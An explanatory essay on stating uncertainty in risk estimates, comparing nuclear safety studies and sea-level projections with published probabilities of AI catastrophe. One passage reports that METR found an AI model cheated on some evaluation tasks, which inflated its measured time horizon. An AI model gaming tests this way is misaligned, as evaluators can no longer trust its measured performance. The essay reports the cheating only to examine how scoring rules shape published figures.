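The projected range for sea-level rise by 2300 combines four estimates that treat the ice sheets differently. One held the rate of ice loss constant after 2100, one extended the assessed results of several models, one used expert elicitation, and one included ice-cliff instability. The range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile among the four, as *Illustrative Multi-Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea-Level Rise* (Turner, 2023) explains. This gave 0.3 to 3.1 metres under low emissions and 1.7 to 6.8 metres under high emissions.

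A range built this way contains the middle 66% of each of the four distributions behind it. If any one of the four is right, or any weighted average of them, the true value has at least a 66% chance of being inside the range, so nobody has to agree on the weights. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee. The IPCC made no likelihood statement for 2300.

The edges of a p-box resemble the percentile curves from a two-loop simulation, but they have no probabilities attached. An analyst can calculate only the lowest and highest possible means from them, so a regulator who compares means with a limit may not get a clear answer. Each edge also comes from whichever method gives the most extreme result, so a new study can widen the box but can't narrow it unless the analyst drops an older study.

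Some planners need a single distribution. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (2024) combines the competing projections into one, with a very likely range of 0.5 to 1.9 metres by 2100 under high emissions. This is easier to use than a p-box, but it depends on how the paper blends the methods, and the range alone doesn't show how far the methods disagree.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

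NUREG-1855, guidance by Drouin and colleagues, gives nuclear analysts a separate procedure for each of the three kinds of epistemic uncertainty.

| Kind | Example | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The failure rate of a diesel generator | Give the input a distribution, carry it through the calculation, and compare the result with the acceptance guideline |
| Model | How pump seals behave when they lose cooling | Identify the assumptions that could affect the decision and test the alternatives |
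| Completeness | Earthquakes, in a study of internal events only | Show that the missing part is unimportant, or deal with it in another way |

The plant's owner first checks the PRA for completeness, by working out which hazards and operating conditions matter to the decision and whether the PRA covers them. If it doesn't, the owner can try to screen out the missing items, initially with a qualitative argument and then with numbers. For example, the owner of a plant far from any airport might be able to dismiss aircraft crashes with a rough upper bound. If an item is too important to dismiss, the owner can extend the PRA, ask for a more limited change to the plant, or add compensating safety measures.

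For model uncertainty, the owner lists the assumptions and notes any that were deliberately chosen to overstate the risk. The owner also records what each assumption affects in the PRA, which may be a single event in the trees, many events, or the structure of the trees. The owner then tests whether a reasonable alternative assumption would take the result past the guideline. Certain assumptions have to be tested together, because two alternatives that each leave the result within the guideline might together take it past.

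The published percentiles usually cover only parameter uncertainty, so readers have to look for the other two kinds in the sensitivity tests and the list of exclusions. Screening works only for omissions that somebody has thought of. For the rest, Drouin and colleagues recommend a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. This can reveal a missing hazard only after the decision has been made, so the interval used for the decision won't include it.

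### The Lewis review of WASH-1400

WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, claimed that its results were accurate to within a factor of 5. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees as a method but were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, though they wrote that they "cannot say by how much".

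They also could not tell whether the central estimates were too high or too low. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too high, but it handled common-cause failures poorly, which probably made the risk look too low.

The group's most detailed example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. The study's analysts estimated the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail, given that a single rod fails with probability 10⁻⁴. If rods fail independently, the probability is 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables every rod, it is 10⁻⁶. The analysts treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric average, 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic average is about 500 times higher, at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the true value lay midway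 between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The analysts also didn't include this uncertainty in the final error bands.

The analysts also did not estimate the uncertainty added by extending their results from the two reactors they studied in detail to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed emergency shutdown by a factor of ten, but many reactors in 1975 lacked this feature.

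Lewis and colleagues accepted that no list of accidents can be complete, so they said analysts should aim to show that the accidents they omitted add little risk. They disagreed among themselves about whether WASH-1400 had shown this. Some thought that undiscovered accidents would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show, for such a complex system, that the total risk was well below the limit set by experience.

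The nuclear industry's replies defended the central estimates more strongly than the error bands. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bands were too small by a factor of 13. According to the journal article *WASH-1400* (1981), EPRI thought the bands were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". Both sides therefore accepted that the bands might be too narrow, and they disagreed mainly about by how much.

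The NRC responded that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. In March 1979, six months after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling water. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this finding.

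The accident is mild evidence, but not proof, that the 1975 estimate was too low or its uncertainty band too narrow. NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years of experience with this general type of reactor, in the United States and abroad. At the 1975 estimate for Surry, 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 3%. At five times that frequency, the top of the study's band, the chance was about 14%.

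### Core damage estimates and the accident record

The record is now much longer, at roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Reactor cores have melted in three accidents at commercial power plants since the mid-1970s: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90% confidence interval of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Surry's published mean from 1990 is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, at the bottom of this interval. Its 90% credible interval of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ overlaps the interval from the accident record.

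However, Surry's figures cover only internal events, which exclude earthquakes and tsunamis like those that caused the Fukushima accident. The table applies Surry's figures to all 20,000 reactor-years, with and without the NRC's two estimates of the plant's earthquake risk.

| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ (mean, internal events) | 0.8 | 5% |
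| 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ (mean, with EPRI's earthquake hazard) | 1.3 | 14% |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (95th percentile, internal events) | 2.6 | 48% |
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (mean, with Livermore's earthquake hazard) | 3.2 | 62% |

The record looks surprising next to the mean for internal events, but ordinary once Livermore's earthquake estimate is included. A regulator who compared the record only with that mean might blame the model's failure rates, when the larger problem could be a hazard the model leaves out.

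Defenders of PRA reply to comparisons like this that three accidents are very few, which is why the confidence interval spans a factor of nearly ten. They also reply that reactor designs vary. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type that has no counterpart among American power plants, and without Chernobyl the interval falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which comfortably includes Surry's mean. But leaving out accidents after the event can only make the record look better, so anyone who does this should also leave out the reactor-years of similar plants.

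Engineers have also modified plants since these accidents, sometimes because a PRA revealed a weakness. Lewis and colleagues mention a valve problem that WASH-1400 had identified as the largest contributor to core melt risk in one type of reactor, and that owners had addressed by 1978. The long-run rate therefore probably overstates today's risk. The recent record is too short to confirm this, because about 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt since Fukushima show only that the rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, at 95% confidence. The modifications don't make the older estimates more accurate, because those estimates described the plants as they were at the time.

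The comparison also treats the Fukushima meltdowns as one accident. Counting reactors instead gives five melted cores, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause, so a confidence interval that assumes independent events doesn't apply. A core damage frequency for a single reactor can't be used to tell how often several reactors will fail together.

### Choosing a remedy

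Widening an interval keeps its percentage the same, so readers can still compare it with other intervals, and the extra uncertainty carries through to later calculations. If the distribution is lognormal, widening it around the same median also raises the mean. With a median of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 5, the mean is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. With an error factor of 25, it is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, so a plant that met a limit of 10⁻⁴ on the mean would fail it. That may be the right result if the model leaves out a great deal, but somebody has to justify the larger error factor. The Lewis group declined to propose any replacement for the factor of 5.

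Lowering the stated probability avoids the need for new endpoints, which may make it easier for a group of authors to agree. But it doesn't describe the tails, which is a serious gap in an estimate of catastrophic risk. The "likely" range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C allows up to a 34% chance of a value outside it, without indicating whether a high value would be nearer 5°C or 7°C.

A second range fills the gap and lets people choose according to what they are building. The designer of a coastal power station might plan for the low-confidence range, while the designer of a car park uses the main one. But planners may then receive weakly supported results too early. Lipscomb (2025) argues that an influential projection of rapid Antarctic ice loss was not ready to guide decisions. It warns of "whiplash" if planners act on such results and later have to reverse their decisions, and proposes that a diverse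 group of experts first judge whether the evidence passes a threshold of confidence. A low-confidence label gives some protection, provided that people who quote the number also quote the label.

Uncertainties described in words are even easier to overlook. Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary of WASH-1400, by far the most widely read part, didn't emphasise the uncertainties enough and that people had misused it in debates about reactor safety. Still, when analysts can't measure an omission, a description in words may be all they can honestly offer. The group recommended that analysts in such cases state the limits of their knowledge and give bounds if possible, without pressure to quantify further.

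Besides warning about Antarctica, the Fifth Assessment Report gave planners a rough amount to add to the likely range, "several tenths of a metre", and a confidence grade for judging how far to trust it. Even so, the 90% range from the elicitation six years later included rises well above the combined total.

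## How do published AI risk figures state their uncertainty?

Few published estimates of catastrophic AI risk include an uncertainty range comparable to Surry's 5th and 95th percentiles. Many are a single number. When there is a range, it usually shows how much the people or language models in a survey disagreed, or how much their average depends on who took part.

### The main estimates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' answers for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. The experts' overall medians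 were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That post also introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading language models.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, the experts assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

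The research group AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2024 results appeared only in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives their mean and median, and the commentator Hanania gives the quartiles. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from the 2023 survey.

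Individual researchers have also published figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

| Source | Event and period | Central value | Interval | What the interval describes | Method |
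|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years; by 2030 and by 2050 | 0.3% and 2% (medians) | None | – | Survey of experts |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of people; by the end of 2030 and of 2050 | 0.47% and 6% (medians) | 1.5–7.5% for 2050 | Lowest and highest of four models | Language model forecasts |
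| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities; late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | 16.9–26.4% | Uncertainty about the panel's mean | Three-round Delphi study |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey (SMARTmania; Hanania) | Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% (median), 18% (mean) | 1–25% | Middle half of the answers | Survey, 1,489 answers |
| Kauk | Same outcome, with no end date | 10% (median) | 3.5–15.8% | Middle 90% of models | 241 language models, five runs each |
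| Hubinger (CBS News) | AI kills all humans; within a decade | More than 10% | None | – | Personal judgment |

### What the ranges describe

The interval from Saeri and colleagues shows how much their mean estimate of 21.5% might have changed if similar experts had taken part instead. It looks most like an interval from a nuclear study, but it describes something quite different. They calculated it by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the experts who answered, sometimes picking the same expert more than once, and calculates that panel's mean. The interval is the middle 95% of these means.

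The individual answers must have varied much more than the interval suggests. For example, if 50 experts rated this risk, an interval of that width would imply that their answers had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With four times as many experts, the interval would be about half as wide, even if nobody knew any more about AI. The closest equivalent in a nuclear study is the standard error of the mean, which analysts try to make negligible by running more samples. Saeri and colleagues state that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

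The quartiles of the AI Impacts survey show disagreement among the researchers. A quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. But the quartiles don't measure how sure each researcher was. Someone who answered 10% might have accepted anything from 1% to 50%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Worried researchers may have been more or less likely to reply than others, and neither the quartiles nor a bootstrap interval would account for that.

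The choice between median and mean also affects how much the answers in this survey series appear to have changed. According to Kauk, the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the next survey they were 10% and 18%. If both pairs of figures come from the same wording of the question, the median doubled while the mean rose by about a tenth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share change their minds.

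AIRO's range for 2050 has a different weakness, because it comes from only four models. It runs from 1.5%, given by Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, given by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median is 6%, so the middle two estimates average 6% and must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's estimate was therefore well below the other three. The mean of the four is about 5.3%. Adding a fifth model could widen the range but could not narrow it.

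Kauk prompted each AI model for both a probability and a 90% interval. Most surveys of people don't ask for an interval. The upper bound was 2.7 percentage points higher when models were set to reason at maximum length than at medium length, while the best estimates barely changed. Estimates were also similar across models, with the middle 90% ranging from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers in 2023.

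This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Language models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys or experts, so Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments. The choice of models also matters, since the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. The same doubt applies to AIRO, though its organisers can reply that a language model matched the superforecasters on their forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is a good reason to take such models seriously on questions that will soon be resolved, but much weaker support for a forecast about 2050, which nobody can score yet.

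### Similar numbers for different events

The table's central values run from 0.3% to 21.5%, and much of that gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The LEAP question requires the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

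LEAP shows how much a threshold can matter. The same experts who gave 2% for the larger catastrophe by 2050 gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by that date. Someone could quote either survey result as "the experts' estimate of catastrophic AI risk", though the second is 31 times the first.

The definitions don't fully explain the difference between the two panels' estimates. The LEAP experts gave such a smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives roughly 16%, though multiplying two medians doesn't give an exact median. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is higher, although it covers only one of 24 kinds of risk and its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. Including intangible harms and using a mean instead of a median may explain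 some of the gap, but the two panels probably also disagree.

Hubinger's estimate can also be compared with LEAP's. An event that kills everyone also kills 10% of people, so his probability for the larger LEAP catastrophe can't be lower than his probability of extinction. He therefore gives it more than 10% within ten years, while the median expert gives it 2% over a much longer period. Like the IPCC's "likely", his figure sets a lower bound but no upper bound, so he could believe the probability is 11% or 90%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a lower bound, of at least 10%, in an interview that SMARTmania describes. Averaging a lower bound with other estimates requires guessing what single figure its author would have given. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss.

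Press reports tend to omit both the definition and the interval. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi result as a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, although a $100 billion loss with no deaths would have met the study's definition.

The institute that runs LEAP had to correct its description of one of its figures. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The average prediction for the "rapid" description was 23%, which the report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after a commenter in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* objected that nobody had asked for a probability. The two quantities can differ a great deal, because an expert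 who was certain that progress would be slow should still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

### Assumptions outside the interval

Saeri and colleagues calculated their 21.5% for a world where governments and companies carry on as they are. When they asked about a world with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the mean fell to 12%, well below the bottom of the published interval. The mean also fell below the published interval for three of the other four risks that the experts rated most severe.

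| Risk | Business as usual, with 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

To forecast what will actually happen, a reader needs a probability for each of the two worlds, which the interval doesn't include. Saeri and colleagues described the second world briefly to avoid anchoring the experts on particular policies, and they acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different policies.

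LEAP's scenarios make an even larger difference. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The figures are 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Publishing both scenarios is similar to what the NRC did with its two earthquake estimates for Surry, and it gives a planner more information than the overall 0.3%. In a comparable AIRO result, the ensemble's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast.

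The clearest example is a measurement of capability, for which there are real data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. But the model had cheated on some tasks, and scoring those attempts more leniently gave more than 270 hours, almost seven times the top of the interval. METR didn't regard the figures as robust.

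The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes one scoring rule, just as a core damage frequency assumes one set of event trees. Better data on the same tasks could narrow the interval without bringing the two scores any closer together. Readers need to see both scores because the appropriate one depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to know how much honest work a model can do would probably count the cheating attempts as failures. Someone worried about what the model might do to reach a goal should at least look at the other score.

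### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The AI safety organisation SaferAI has come closer to a nuclear-style calculation. Its researchers build up the risk estimate from smaller quantities, ask experts how uncertain each one is, and carry that uncertainty through to the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

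Each of the nine models estimates the expected annual economic damage from one kind of attack. It multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

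The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past cases and data on cyber threats, and had an expert review each model. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of computer security tasks. A developer could then test a new system on the tasks and get a risk estimate without assembling the experts again.

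Nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For each factor, they gave a lowest, highest and best value, and said how confident they were that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Choosing their own confidence level is easier for experts than estimating a 5th percentile, but two experts can then give the same range with different levels of confidence.

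Suppose two experts say that an attacker makes between 10 and 50 attempts a year, but one is 90% sure and the other is 70% sure. If the analysts fit a lognormal distribution to each answer, the first expert's 90% interval is 10 to 50 and the second's is about 6 to 80. Ignoring the stated confidence would make the second expert look too certain. The final interval also depends on how well people judge their own confidence, and the experts in this study varied widely in how confident they were that they could do this.

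A computer then draws a value for each factor from one expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get an annual damage figure. It repeats this many times for each expert and pools the results with equal weight. The resulting mixture distribution reflects both how unsure each expert was and how much they disagreed.

Calculating a separate total for each expert is sensible, because an expert who gives a high value for one factor may well give high values for the rest. Say one expert expects 10 attackers to make 10 attempts each per year, and another expects 100 attackers to make 100 each. Their totals are 100 and 10,000 attempts a year, an average of 5,050. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying gives 55 × 55, or only 3,025. Averaging the factors first is much the same mistake as ignoring the state-of-knowledge correlation in a nuclear model.

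Equal weights give a lone dissenter a lot of influence over the upper end of the mixture. With nine experts, each supplies 11% of the results. If one expects far more damage than the others, that expert can account for all of the top 5% of the mixture and most of its mean.

Like the Surry calculation, SaferAI's single Monte Carlo loop covers only epistemic uncertainty. It produces a distribution for the expected annual damage, which is an average over good and bad years. If each year had a known 10% chance of one attack costing $10 billion, the expected annual damage would be exactly $1 billion. The analysts would then have no uncertainty to report, even though the damage in any given year would be either zero or $10 billion.

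Murray, Barrett and colleagues give two examples of the kind of statement they want to make. One is that, if a system's benchmark score is above some level, "we can be 90% confident" that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A single epistemic loop can support that. The other is that damage in a year has a given probability of exceeding a given amount. The analysts would also need an inner loop for that, to simulate how many attacks succeed in a particular year and what they cost. A regulator who cares about the worst year in twenty needs the second kind of statement.

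The main result is that the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI in seven of the nine models. Systems that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks would raise it significantly further. All four factors contributed, so AI appeared to help attackers increase both the number and the quality of their attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

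Human experts couldn't supply estimates for every scenario, so the researchers also used simulated experts, which are language models told to answer like specialists. Where both groups estimated the same scenario, they largely agreed on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts gave a lower total risk and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI systems. If that pattern holds for the scenarios without a human panel, the intervals there are narrower than human experts would have made them, particularly for the more capable systems that regulators worry about.

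Murray and colleagues give two reasons for publishing numbers that nobody should rely on yet. Exact figures let experts find out precisely where they disagree, and they make a model easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and recorded losses don't change, the analysts know they have to look for the error. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage could fit almost any outcome. This is a good argument for publishing the figures, so long as regulators who see them also see the warning not to rely on them yet.

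### Bands and verbal grades

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed a format more precise than a word but less precise than a single number. An assessor places the likelihood of a harmful scenario in one of several bands, which have defined odds and span orders of magnitude. The assessor also grades the severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and reads the overall risk from a ten-level matrix. Jackson and colleagues add that assessors record their assumptions and the sources of uncertainty, then collect the results in a "risk report card".

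This use of bands resembles the IPCC's criterion C, which applies to quantities known only to an order of magnitude. Unlike the IPCC's likelihood words, the bands can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

Bands become harder to use when an assessor has to combine them. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If an assessor can only place each probability within a band that spans a factor of ten, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest, a range three bands wide. If the errors are independent and every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval for the product still spans a factor of about 46. Reporting the result as a single band would therefore overstate its precision.

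AI developers often describe risk in words alone. Anthropic has graded misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, as "very low" or "low". These grades rank risks but don't show how large they are. For a catastrophe, "very low" could reasonably mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse to distinguish the two. Readers need a numerical range with each grade to compare it with another developer's.

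Researchers' warnings can be just as hard to interpret. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The statement gives no number for the probability or the period. Two people could agree with it even if one had in mind a 1% risk within five years and the other a 30% risk within one year.

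The EU's Code of Practice would accept estimates in nearly all of these formats. The Code calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of a systemic risk. Developers may give these as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and they may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The Code's examples include a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and one that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. One developer could therefore submit a full distribution and another the word "unlikely", and a regulator couldn't tell from the submissions which developer had reported the higher risk.

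## What does an interval around the probability of a one-off catastrophe mean?

Suppose an AI researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, with an interval of 1–30%. Surry's interval described an accident frequency, which engineers could in principle check by running many identical plants for many years. Nobody can do that for an event that happens at most once, and a single outcome won't show whether 10% was right or whether the interval was too narrow. The interval could mean at least six different things, so readers need to know which one the researcher meant.

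| What the interval describes | What the researcher claims | What would narrow it | When two such intervals are comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An underlying chance | The world has some chance of catastrophe, probably between 1% and 30% | Evidence about causes, such as how well safeguards work | When both researchers define the chance in the same way and give the same percentage interval |
| The spread of experts' answers | Most experts answered between 1% and 30% | Evidence or discussion that brings experts closer together, but not simply more experts | When they cover the same share of similar groups |
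| Sampling error in a survey median | Another sample of similar experts would probably have a median in this range | More respondents | Only as measures of how precise the surveys are |
| The range across model assumptions | The most optimistic assumptions give 1% and the most pessimistic give 30% | Evidence that rules out an assumption | When both researchers varied the same assumptions |
| Expected revision | After more study, the researcher would probably give a figure in this range | Doing the study, or finding that it can't teach much | When both researchers have the same study in mind |
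| Imprecise probability | The evidence allows any probability from 1% to 30% and favours none of them | Evidence, plus a rule for discarding probabilities | When both researchers set the same standard for including a probability |

The underlying chance is hard to define, because it depends on what the researcher holds fixed. If the researcher fixes only today's technology, the chance has to allow for the different decisions governments might make. Fixing those decisions too moves the chance closer to 0 or 100%. Two researchers with identical beliefs could therefore publish different intervals. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and adds that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, which seems to refer to an underlying chance. Even the outcome would reveal little about such a chance. If the chance is either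 1% or 30%, a century without a catastrophe favours 1% by only about 1.4 to 1.

The range of survey answers and the confidence interval for their median are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly in width. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the 1,489 answers ran from 1% to 25%. A 95% interval for the median would run only from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile of the answers. With 15 respondents, it would be about as wide as the range of the middle half.

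### Does a single probability contain all the uncertainty?

Many decision theorists would say that none of these intervals matters for a one-time decision. Suppose a government can spend $5 billion to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. One adviser is sure that the chance of the catastrophe is 10%. Another gives a 31% probability that the chance is 30% and a 69% probability that it is 1%, which also averages 10%. Either way, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the government should spend the money. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) explain in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that expected utility theory treats a known probability the same as an equal probability based on ambiguous evidence.

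The argument works only if the 10% is a mean. Bates calls means misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and a mean can be a poor guide to what is most likely. But the second adviser, who also thinks the chance is probably only 1%, should still recommend spending the money.

The argument also assumes that the government has to decide now. If it can commission a study first, the two advisers should value the study very differently, which a reader who saw only "10%" couldn't know. The first adviser expects to learn nothing from it. The second expects to find out whether the chance is 30%, in which case the government spends the $5 billion, or 1%, in which case it accepts an expected loss of $1 billion. By the second adviser's estimate, the study lowers the expected cost from $5 billion to about $2.2 billion, so it is worth up to $2.8 billion.

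Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, when intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked them to try other ways of gathering information. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team later put the probability at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. By spring 2011 the officials had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and the people in the compound might leave or discover the surveillance. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and it was decisive in Obama's choice to order the raid.

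Two people who give the same probability can also differ in how much new evidence should change it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has seen no tosses. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, both now put the chance of heads at 50%. If the next toss lands heads, the first person should move to 50.5% and the second to 67%. Philosophers call a probability's stability under new evidence its resilience, or resiliency.

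Defenders of a single probability can accept both points, because beliefs about what a study will show are ordinary probabilities. The points support reporting how much a study is expected to change the estimate, but not a survey's sampling error or an unweighted range of assumptions.

### Aversion to ambiguity

Some people reject the decision rule itself, because they prefer known risks to unknown ones. The standard example, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

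Whether these people are making a mistake has long been disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that such people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet usually knows something about the odds. That habit is sensible with a bookmaker, but a draw from an urn involves no opponent trying to win. An ambiguity-averse government might nonetheless plan for the worst value in the interval and treat the 10% as 30%. Its decision would then depend entirely on the upper end, which a cautious researcher can raise by including more assumptions.

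The case for caring about ambiguity is stronger when a decision harms other people. A jury shouldn't convict on a strong hunch, even one that is probably right. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgment because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided against a strike, reportedly because his policy required an imminent threat and low confidence made a strike hard to justify. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material.

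Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. They tested this division on 223 national security officials, who read scenarios such as a proposed hostage rescue. They varied the probability that the hostages were in a compound (60% or 75%) and, separately, the description of each kind of confidence. All three kinds of confidence affected how the officials judged the decisions. This shows that experienced officials use the information, but it doesn't show whether they use it well.

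### Sets of probabilities

The most radical interpretation of the interval comes from imprecise probability, in which a person holds a set of probabilities instead of one. Philosophers compare the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise view. In the example, some members say 1%, others say 30%, and the best estimate of 10% has no special status. A researcher who publishes a best estimate is therefore adding a judgment that the set doesn't contain.

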